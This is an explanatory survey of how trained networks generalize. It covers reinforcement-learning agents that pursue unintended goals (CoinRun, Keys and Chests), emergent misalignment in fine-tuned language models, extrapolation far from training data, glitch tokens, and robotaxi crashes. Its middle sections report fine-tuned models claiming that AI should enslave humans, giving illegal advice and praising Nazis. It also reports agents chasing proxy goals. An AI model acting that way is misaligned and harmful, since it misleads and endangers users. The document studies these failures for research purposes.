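An agent can learn an unintended goal even if that goal doesn't match the intended one perfectly during training. In a task called Keys and Chests, agents earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

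Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in each experiment was consistent across several random seeds.

### Why a few separating levels barely affect the average

The designers could have ruled out "go right" by placing some coins elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and that a larger share helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level found coins anywhere. Mazes required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues varied the position of a piece of cheese within a region at one corner, the agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

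That 2% sufficed in CoinRun is surprising, because so small a share hardly changes the average reward. Scale the reward so that it lies between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels that separate the two goals. Suppose that an agent with the wrong goal does perfectly on all other levels and loses L on average, compared with a perfect agent, on the separating ones. Its shortfall over the whole training distribution is

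(1 − α)·0 + α·L = αL ≤ α.

The calculation is the same as for the rare region A, with levels in place of inputs. If separating levels make up a share β of the levels in use, the shortfall in use is βL. In CoinRun, an agent that ignores the coin might still hit it about 55.5% of the time, so L is roughly 0.445. With α = 2%, an agent with the wrong goal loses about 0.9% of the available reward during training. It loses 44.5% in use if every level has a randomly placed coin.

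Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) state this as a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If training stops within ε of the best average reward, and α is no larger than ε, the resulting agent may pursue the wrong goal on every level. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on how strongly the rare mistakes affect learning, and in CoinRun their effect was evidently strong enough to prevent it.

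Researchers built three small grid worlds and trained agents on fixed mixes of levels, in which the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from the unintended one ranged from 0.001% to 10%. A small share often was not enough to teach the intended goal. When the cheese was usually in the corner of a maze, agents learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels had it elsewhere. A version of Keys and Chests also needed about 10%. When the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough to stop agents from going to the dish instead.

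### Choosing the levels on which the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to change what training optimises. An agent's regret on a level θ is the best achievable reward minus the reward that the agent gets:

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ).

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and V is the expected reward. Minimax-regret training adds a second program, the adversary, which picks levels where the agent's regret is high. The agent trains on those levels to reduce its regret. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary supplies more of them, however rare they were at the start.

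If the agent can see the whole level, a single policy can act optimally on every level, with a regret of 0. Training that comes within ε of this ideal leaves a regret of at most ε on the worst possible mix of levels, and therefore on any mix of these levels the agent meets in use. The guaranteed bound no longer depends on the share α.

Real training only approximates this. All the regret-based methods tested learned the right goal in the cheese-in-the-corner mazes when α was 1%, and some did so at lower values. The strongest version could edit levels as well as select them, and it used the known maximum reward for each level. It was robust in all three environments at every positive α tested, down to one level in 100,000.

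Knowing the best achievable reward is a large advantage, but the researchers obtained it by solving each maze with a separate algorithm, which is seldom possible outside a toy problem. The practical alternative is to use the highest reward earned so far on that level. This worked badly in Keys and Chests because agents rarely did well by chance on the levels that distinguished the goals, so the estimates understated regret there. With these estimates, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

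The adversary also needs separating levels to amplify, and it had none when the original mix contained none and its edits could not create any. When its edits could move the cheese away from the corner, training succeeded even at α = 0. Designers therefore need a simulator that can produce separating cases and a reward that is correct in them, but they don't need to know which wrong goal to look for. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such cases.

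### Predicting which objects an agent will pursue

If agents settle on the same unintended goal each time, that goal should be predictable from their training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one stage of training, and the other 96 had a second stage, usually with a different goal. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of 276 pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes that had not occurred in training.

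The agents' choices between two objects were mostly consistent, even though no training maze in this group contained two objects. Brown and Young used three quarters of an agent's pairs to give each object a score, like a chess rating. For 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But the preference for shape was not universal, since an agent trained on a red diamond pursued red objects more strongly than diamonds, and Langosco and colleagues' agents had also followed colour. Earlier goals also continued to affect the choices, so an agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds.

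To predict these preferences from the training stages alone, Brown and Young built a small model of how goals form. Each object has a value v, which is the sum of a value for its colour and one for its shape. The probability that the agent reaches object a before object b is

e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Training on a goal raises its value and also raises or lowers the values of other objects, depending on how similar they are to it. If all values start at zero and training runs to completion, an object h ends up with the fraction k(h, g)/k(g, g) of the value of the goal g, where k measures similarity. The researchers estimated these similarities from the agents' behaviour. By their estimates, training on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63% of the goal's value and a red diamond about 29%. The model therefore predicts that the agent will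 usually choose the blue cross.

Here the researchers added agents that had trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze, bringing the total to 298 agents. The model used the same 57 fitted parameters for all of them. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 88% of pairs, again excluding near-ties, while a version that ignored everything before the last stage of training reached only 77%. When the researchers left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the full model's accuracy was 79%.

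Those figures describe agents that the researchers had used to fit the model, but the model predicted the behavior of new agents nearly as well. Its average error, a measure of the mismatch between predicted and observed frequencies, was 0.151 on the agents used for fitting and 0.153 on agents with held-out training histories. Treating all outcomes as equally likely gave an error of 0.368. Even a model fitted separately to each agent's choices, with one score per object, had an error of at least 0.092.

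Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so they did not directly measure how much the seed matters. But a model given only the training stages could not have predicted the agents' choices this well if the seed had largely determined them. All the agents used the same network design and learning algorithm, however, and the mazes were simple. The similarities would have to be estimated again for a different network, and it is unclear what would replace colour and shape in a more realistic task.

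### Insecure code and answers to unrelated questions

Language models can also generalize from their training in unintended ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Each answer was code that contained a security vulnerability, with no mention of it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of held-out requests.

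The researchers then asked the model eight questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of the answers were misaligned. In some, the model asserted that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave illegal advice or praised Nazi ideology. The original model gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

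The training examples fit a narrow rule, "write insecure code when someone asks for code", as well as a broad one, "give harmful answers". Three control experiments rule out simpler explanations:

| Fine-tuning data | Result on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, given without warning | Broad misalignment |
| Secure code for similar requests | No similar effect |
| The same insecure code, but requested by the user, for example for teaching | No similar effect |
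| Compliance with harmful requests | No similar effect, though the model complied with harmful requests |

The teaching condition is the most informative because it kept the same code and changed only the request. It suggests that the effect depends on what the examples imply about the assistant's intent. The last condition shows that the model had not simply lost its safety training, since models trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests while giving harmful answers to innocent ones.

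Training data without code can also cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers, which often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Fine-tuning on these sequences, with the instruction removed, produced misaligned answers, mainly when the questions had a format similar to the training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, found the same effect in models fine-tuned on incorrect advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. All eight produced more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtly wrong advice produced slightly more than obviously wrong advice.

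One explanation is that a model represents many kinds of harmful behaviour with the same internal features, so training that strengthens those features for one task strengthens them for others. Betley and colleagues cite the OpenAI study, which found that fine-tuning strengthened a "toxic persona" feature that then became active on unrelated questions. They also rule out companies' safety training as the only cause, because when the researchers placed the questions inside a piece of code, the effect occurred in a model that had received no such training.

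### Why the broad rule wins

Shared features would make broad misalignment possible, but they don't explain why training would produce it instead of the narrow rule. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) investigated this by setting out to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced harmful answers to about 60% of medical questions and 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not remove the general misalignment while preserving the bad medical advice. The general misalignment disappeared only when bad advice was diluted to about one part in twelve, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

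They succeeded by adding a penalty to the training loss that grew with the difference between the new model's answers and the original model's answers on subjects other than medicine. The new model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The model could therefore learn the narrow rule, although ordinary training did not produce it.

Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions. The general one achieved a lower loss on the medical training examples with smaller changes to the model's parameters, and its loss rose more slowly when they added random noise to those changes. When they removed the penalty from a model that had learned the narrow solution and continued training, the model went back to the general one. They obtained these results with three types of small add-on to the network, the simplest being a single vector added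 to its internal activity. These add-ons may favour simple rules, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison with training that can change all the parameters.

It is odd that a model should give bad medical advice more reliably if it gives bad advice about everything. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow solution needs an internal check for whether a question is medical, and that occasional errors in this check are expensive. The loss for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word in the training example. As an illustration, suppose the general solution always gives the harmful word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The narrow one gives it 0.55 in 95% of cases, but only 0.001 when the check fails. Its average loss is

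0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 6.91 ≈ 0.91,

which is higher, although it does better in 19 cases out of 20. A reader objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, so the check should hardly ever fail. The researcher presented the idea as a possibility, and the post leaves open why models have such an efficient representation of general misalignment in the first place.

When the penalty was too weak, the model gave no misaligned answers in the test, but misalignment appeared once the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned changes. The model had learned the general solution too faintly for the test to detect, so a clean test result doesn't prove that this kind of penalty worked.

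### A search for better-aligned solutions

If a model learns the broad rule only by chance, training it differently might lead it to learn a better one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. Between runs, they varied how the size of the parameter updates rose and fell during training. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other.

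The largest apparent advantage in harmlessness was 18.8 points out of 100 on 24 general user questions, but it shrank to 4.1 points with 200 questions. On a separate set of questions about harmful subjects, it fell from 15.7 points with 24 questions to 2.1 with 320. Most of the apparent advantage was therefore noise. Training loss was a much better guide to the outcome, since runs that fitted the financial advice more closely were generally more misaligned.

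This agrees with the findings of Soligo and colleagues, whose narrow solution had a higher training loss than the general one and so would not have counted as a success here. But the search covered only one model and one dataset. Many runs also had almost identical training curves, so they may never have moved far from one another. Zhang and colleagues say that the runs may all have reached the same solution.

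The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. Fine-tuning on the most downvoted human-written answers from a chemistry forum caused broad misalignment. Fine-tuning on the most upvoted answers also caused it, to a lesser degree, so harmful intent in the data can't be the whole explanation.

### How stable the effect is

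Later studies agree that narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment, but differ on how reliably it does so. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the original result on GPT-4o and then tested models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Models that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more (r = −0.60). The study also cites earlier work that found no emergent misalignment after training one Qwen model on insecure code.

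*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. The length of the answers explained much of why a handful of good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the content, they could misalign and realign models repeatedly.

The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the test questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures with different shares of insecure code, and found that adding a coding context to the eight standard questions increased misalignment. On average the rate rose with the share of insecure code, but for some questions it peaked at an intermediate share, and for others misalignment appeared suddenly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that measured rates change substantially when a different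 judge scores the same answers, and that the usual test doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The 20% that Betley and colleagues measured is therefore best read as evidence that the effect exists, rather than as an estimate of how often a fine-tuned model would cause harm.

### Open behaviour or a regular preference

In CoinRun, both rules earned full reward on every training level, so no held-out test on similar levels could have told them apart. Langosco and colleagues therefore describe the problem as underspecification. But the network and learning algorithm consistently favoured one of the rules the data allowed. Agents trained with different seeds behaved the same way, and Brown and Young could predict most of their agents' preferences from the training history.

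Emergent misalignment fits the definition less well, because the general solution had a lower training loss than the narrow one. If the difference is larger than the tolerance ε, the narrow solution is not in the near-optimal set. But the two solutions gave the advice they were trained to give about equally often (60% and 65% of the time), which matters more to a user than training loss. Ordinary fine-tuning did not require the model to keep its other answers unchanged. The penalty added that requirement but raised the training loss.

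The same conditions tend to produce the same preference, but it can still be hard to predict. Betley and colleagues did not expect their finding, and details such as the length or format of an answer can change the outcome. Brown and Young needed hundreds of trained agents to fit a model for one kind of maze.

Retraining would not reveal such a preference either, because fifty CoinRun agents that all run right will agree on every level. Exposing the mistake requires testing them on levels where the coin is somewhere else.

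## What networks output on inputs far from their training data

The CoinRun levels with a moved coin still had the same walls, enemies and obstacles as the training levels. Inputs in use can differ much more from the training data. A sensor may return a reading ten times higher than any before, or a user may type a word that the training text hardly contained. The training data don't determine a network's output on such inputs, but researchers have found some regularity in it, with a pattern that depends on the kind of input.

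The training data alone do not determine the output far from them, as with the two epidemics that began the same way. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this mathematically with the sine curve and a degree-nine polynomial that approximates it. Between −π and π the two differ by at most 0.007, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9.

### Confidence that grows with distance

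Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same units are active, each output is a linear function of the input. The network's function is therefore piecewise linear, made of flat pieces that meet at creases.

Take a classifier that separates class A from class B by a single measurement x, with training data between 0 and 3. Suppose that A's score exceeds B's by

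s(x) = 2·max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 2) − 1,

and that the classifier converts this gap into a probability for A in the usual way, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Beyond x = 2 both units are active and the gap is simply x − 1. At x = 3, the edge of the data, confidence in A is 88%. At x = 10 it is 99.99%, although no training example bears on what the right answer is there. It could be B, or neither.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens with any number of inputs and classes. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so an input that keeps being scaled up eventually enters one piece and stays there. From then on, the top class's lead over the others grows linearly with distance, and confidence approaches 100%. This holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes' scores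 have the same slope on that piece. The toy classifier breaks this condition below x = 1, where both units are off and confidence in B stays at 73% however far x falls. Hein and colleagues consider such a case hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

A common way to correct overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a fixed number. In the example, dividing by 10 only moves the point where confidence reaches 99.99% from x = 10 to x = 91.

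The theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum. The researchers tested how much this matters by scaling up images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixels outside the permitted range, but after the researchers forced those pixels back into it, confidence still exceeded 95% on at least 98.7% of the images. Networks trained to be unsure about noise usually needed a larger factor, but scaling always produced high confidence eventually.

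Hein and colleagues also proved that in radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to stored training examples, confidence becomes almost evenly spread over the classes far from the data. A more common design uses layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within a layer to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that in idealised networks of infinite width without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit, while a single such layer keeps the expected output bounded for every training set. In small real networks with layer normalisation, the outputs levelled off soon after the end of the data instead of continuing the last trend.

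A bounded output can still be wrong with high confidence, since a score gap of 10 corresponds to a probability of 99.995%. Ziomek and colleagues also show that the guarantee depends on how training proceeds. Some networks with layer normalisation fit the training data as well as possible but still have arbitrarily large outputs on other inputs. In the idealised setting, gradual training from random starting values avoids these networks.

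### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks' predictions moved closer to a constant as test inputs became less like the training data. This constant was roughly the single answer that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. The researchers trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, and tested them on unfamiliar inputs such as noisy photographs, sketches, and skin images from other countries.

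On inputs far from its training data, a classifier's output tends toward the frequency of each class in that data, which is 10% each for ten equally common classes. The output of a network that predicts a number with a margin of uncertainty tends toward the training average with a wide margin. In this second case the predicted margin grew, which helps rule out the simpler explanation that outputs merely shrink on strange inputs.

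The researchers measured how far the test inputs were from the training inputs by having a simple classifier try to tell them apart. The score is the average probability the classifier gives to the test inputs being test inputs, which is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if it separates them perfectly. A test set that is easy to recognise isn't always hard for the network. For example, a set containing only one familiar type of training image would score high, although the network might do well on it. The Amazon result is also weaker evidence because the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident about inputs they misclassify anyway.

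Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to signals shrinking inside the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds constants called biases. After training, the weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and the signals from training inputs mostly lie along them. Signals from unfamiliar inputs align less with these directions, so they shrink from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. The researchers calculated what a network would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the best constant answer. They also proved, for a simplified type of ReLU network, that signals outside a narrow range of directions can easily collapse.

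This pattern has exceptions. Digits that the researchers had altered to mislead a classifier produced larger internal signals than ordinary digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs followed the pattern when the researchers blurred the faces, but predicted higher ages when they added impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

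### Why both findings can hold for one network

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes the difference between growing and constant outputs mainly to architecture. It claims divergence only for networks that predict an unbounded number and have no normalisation. Architecture explains part of the difference, but Kang and colleagues found similar shrinking signals in networks with and without normalisation. The size of the input also matters.

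In a ReLU network with constants only in its last layer, the score gap is a signal plus a constant, and multiplying the input by a positive factor multiplies the signal by the same factor. If an unfamiliar image produces a signal of 0.3 and the constant is 0.1, the gap is 0.4 and confidence is 60%. Multiplying every pixel value by 30 raises the gap to 9.1 and confidence to 99.99%. The theorem of Hein and colleagues concerns inputs whose values grow without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues changed the content of images while keeping their pixel values in the normal range.

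Hein and colleagues' measurements on ordinary-sized images fall between these two accounts. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on familiar test images, 80% on house numbers and 83% on noise. Confidence fell, as expected from a drift towards a constant, but stayed far above the 10% of an even split. When the researchers searched around each noise image for changes that raised confidence, it reached 100%.

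### Choosing a constant that abstains

If a network drifts towards a known constant, a developer can try to make that constant a safe action. Kang and colleagues tested this with a classifier that earns +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the classifier is right with probability p, the expected reward for answering is

p·1 + (1 − p)·(−4) = 5p − 4,

which is positive only if p is above 80%.

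The researchers trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action, then had it take the action with the highest predicted reward. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, while abstaining earns 0, so the constant answer favours abstention. On four datasets, the network abstained more often as the images became less familiar. It earned about as much as a standard classifier on familiar images and increasingly more on unfamiliar ones.

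The standard classifier was a weak baseline, however, because it couldn't abstain. The comparison would be fairer if it had the 80% threshold as well. The researchers did this only for a third method, which they also tuned on the unfamiliar test data to estimate the best achievable result. They don't claim that their own method is the best available.

Whether this design works also depends on the mix of classes. If 95% of the scans in a medical training set are healthy, answering "healthy" every time earns 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75 on average. The best constant output is then "healthy" rather than abstaining, so a network that drifted towards it on unfamiliar scans would clear them instead of passing them to a doctor. Preventing this would require a heavier penalty for missed disease.

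### Questions that a language model can't answer

Language models show a related pattern, with a different constant. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards, to answer questions. They rated a question as unfamiliar if the model had done badly on it before fine-tuning. These unfamiliar questions had the same form as those in the fine-tuning data, so they were unusual only in the knowledge they required.

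The researchers proposed that fine-tuning teaches a model to make a blind guess on unfamiliar questions, based on the answers in its unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. They tested this on multiple-choice questions, with fine-tuning data in which the correct answer was B for half the unfamiliar examples and C for the other half. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached 50% B and 50% C. When the answers in the unfamiliar examples were spread evenly across the four letters, the predictions approached 25% for each.

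In another test, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know". The model learned to say this mainly when a question was unfamiliar. Spreading the same number of these answers at random over all the examples did not have this effect, so the model had not simply learned to use the phrase often.

Rewards can have the same influence. If a right answer scores +2 and a wrong one −3, a random guess among four options scores −1.75 on average. With these rewards, the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, and increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0. A model that invents an answer may therefore be doing what its fine-tuning rewarded.

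### Tokens that training hardly touched

Before a language model processes a text, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model has a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, and it learns how to use a token as input from the training texts that contain it. If a token almost never occurs in those texts, its vector stays close to its random starting values or changes for reasons unrelated to the token's meaning.

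Such tokens exist because developers usually build the vocabulary before they train the model, and often from different text. The tokeniser starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. A string that is common in the tokeniser's sample gets its own token, even if developers later filter pages containing it from the model's training data.

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes the best-known example, the token "SolidGoldMagikarp". Rumbelow and Watkins found it by accident while looking for the tokens at the centres of clusters of vectors, where the same odd strings kept turning up. Many of these strings lay close to the average of all the vectors. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute". A version of GPT-3 responded to similar tokens with evasions such as "I can't hear you", unrelated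 words or insults.

Commenters on the post traced several of the strings to usernames in a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. The names probably occurred often enough to get their own tokens, and the developers then removed the nearly wordless comments from the training text. When one commenter asked ChatGPT what another of these tokens meant and then told it to repeat the question, it replied "What is?". So a model can treat a rarely trained token as missing, as well as mistake it for another word.

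Rumbelow and Watkins asked the models to repeat all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. They found 374 problem tokens and classed about 133 of them as truly weird. Most of the others were fragments that the models completed, such as "ysics", which they repeated as "physics". Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched more systematically by picking out suspicious vectors and then confirming the candidates by prompting. Rarely trained tokens typically made up about 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary.

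Current models still mishandle some tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) tested every token in ten open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, and classed 12% to 20% of each vocabulary as faulty. It counted a token as faulty if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. A model can fail to count the letters of a common word, so these figures don't mean that the share of rarely trained tokens has grown.

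Tang and colleagues also cite reports about closed models. In one, GPT-5 responded with a Malayalam word when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population". Their example for Claude Opus 5 appears to show a different problem. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) describes strange responses to "see the below", an unfinished phrase made up of ordinary words, and suggests that the model was continuing what looked like an incomplete prompt.

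Tang and colleagues propose a repair that supports the usual explanation of these failures. Without changing the model, it replaces a faulty token with smaller tokens that spell the same text. For example, one model described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, but correctly described an icon library when the name contained a space. On average, the replacement fixed 85% of the faulty tokens. The models could therefore handle most of these strings, but not as single tokens.

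### Which inputs each finding covers

The findings concern different kinds of input:

| Input | Usual output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Values far larger than in training, in a ReLU network without normalisation | Near-certainty about one class | The gap between scores grows with distance |
| Unfamiliar images or text of ordinary size | Closer to the best constant answer | The internal signal shrinks and constants dominate |
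| Questions beyond a fine-tuned language model's knowledge | The kind of answer given in unfamiliar fine-tuning examples | Fine-tuning teaches a blind guess |
| Images altered to mislead the network, and some kinds of noise | Further from the constant | The input produces a strong internal signal |
| Rarely trained tokens | Wrong words, evasions or no answer | Training hardly adjusted the token's vector |

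Behaviour far from the data is therefore often predictable in outline, but the details can remain arbitrary. The theorem of Hein and colleagues guarantees that the network will be confident in some class, but which class depends on slopes in a region that may contain no training examples. The age estimates for blurred and noisy faces show that it can also be hard to predict which pattern an input will follow.

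*Exactness at Inference* points out that a plausible constant output may be more dangerous than an absurdly large one, because people are less likely to suspect it. Anybody would notice that an age estimate of 400 is wrong, but an estimate near the training average looks like an ordinary answer.

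## Driverless cars in rare road events

The effect of a network's output on an unfamiliar input depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Driverless cars use learned models to recognise objects and predict their movements, while other software, often written by hand, controls when the car brakes, pulls over or calls for help. When a car fails in an unusual situation, a learned model may have produced a wrong output, or engineers may not have written rules for that situation. Retraining might change the model's output, but every retrained copy would still run with the same incomplete rules.

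### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in emergencies. The federal accident investigators published the car's record of the last six seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

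| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
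| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it had no record of her steady movement across the road. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. It did not assign pedestrians a goal of crossing unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

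By the time the software registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. After that, the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. It hit her at 39 mph. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference.

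The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The operator had been streaming a video on a phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

The unstable classification resembles the failures in earlier sections, and a differently trained model might have classified correctly. But the discarded positions, the missing goal and the braking delay were design decisions. The situation was also not rare. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had encountered people crossing away from crosswalks and were trained to expect them.

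### San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in the lane beside one of these taxis and threw her into its path. The taxi hit her, stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the sequence in an analysis that Cruise (2024) released.

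The taxi had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision between them. But its planning software checked only whether either would enter the taxi's path, so the taxi did not slow down. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. As she tumbled, the taxi's software recognised her only intermittently. The taxi started to brake a quarter of a second before impact, because something was in the road ahead, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

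The software then used the last tracked position to determine where the impact had occurred. Just before the collision, the taxi's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, and the software wrongly registered a side impact. Cruise had programmed the taxi to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision of this kind, but to pull over after a side collision. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not recognise this because of an error in its map, so the taxi set off again less than a tenth of a second after stopping. It stopped permanently after the software detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others.

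Equally good models might differ in how they track a tumbling person, so underspecification could have contributed. However, Exponent found that the intermittent classification did not contribute to the dragging, because after a collision the software treated any unidentified object as a possible pedestrian. The dragging resulted partly from the wrong position, the map error, and the rule that allowed the taxi to move before anyone had established where the pedestrian was.

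Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the taxi should have waited for Cruise's remote staff. They connected within five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. But NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, investigated earlier reports of Cruise cars getting stuck and noted that a stationary vehicle can increase the risk of a crash. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to move its cars out of traffic quickly.

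It is less clear whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver probably could not have, and that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted to the Nissan's impact. But Exponent also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the collision, and the Nissan had struck her 2.1 seconds before that point. A car programmed to brake when it detects a collision in the next lane would therefore have had some time to spare.

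### San Francisco, 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Videos showed driverless taxis from Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage. It does not say how many cars stopped, or how many of those were waiting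 for an answer.

According to Waymo, the cars recognised the dark signals and had a rule for them. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. It had not planned for so many requests at once, so its account describes a failure of capacity rather than underspecification.

### When every car asks for help at once

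A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars has 20 remote assistants, each of whom needs one minute to answer a request. On an ordinary day, each car drives for an average of two hours between requests, so the fleet sends about eight requests a minute, and the assistants can answer 20. If the cars run into difficulty independently, the number of requests in a minute has a standard deviation of about √8, or about 3, so the assistants have ample spare capacity.

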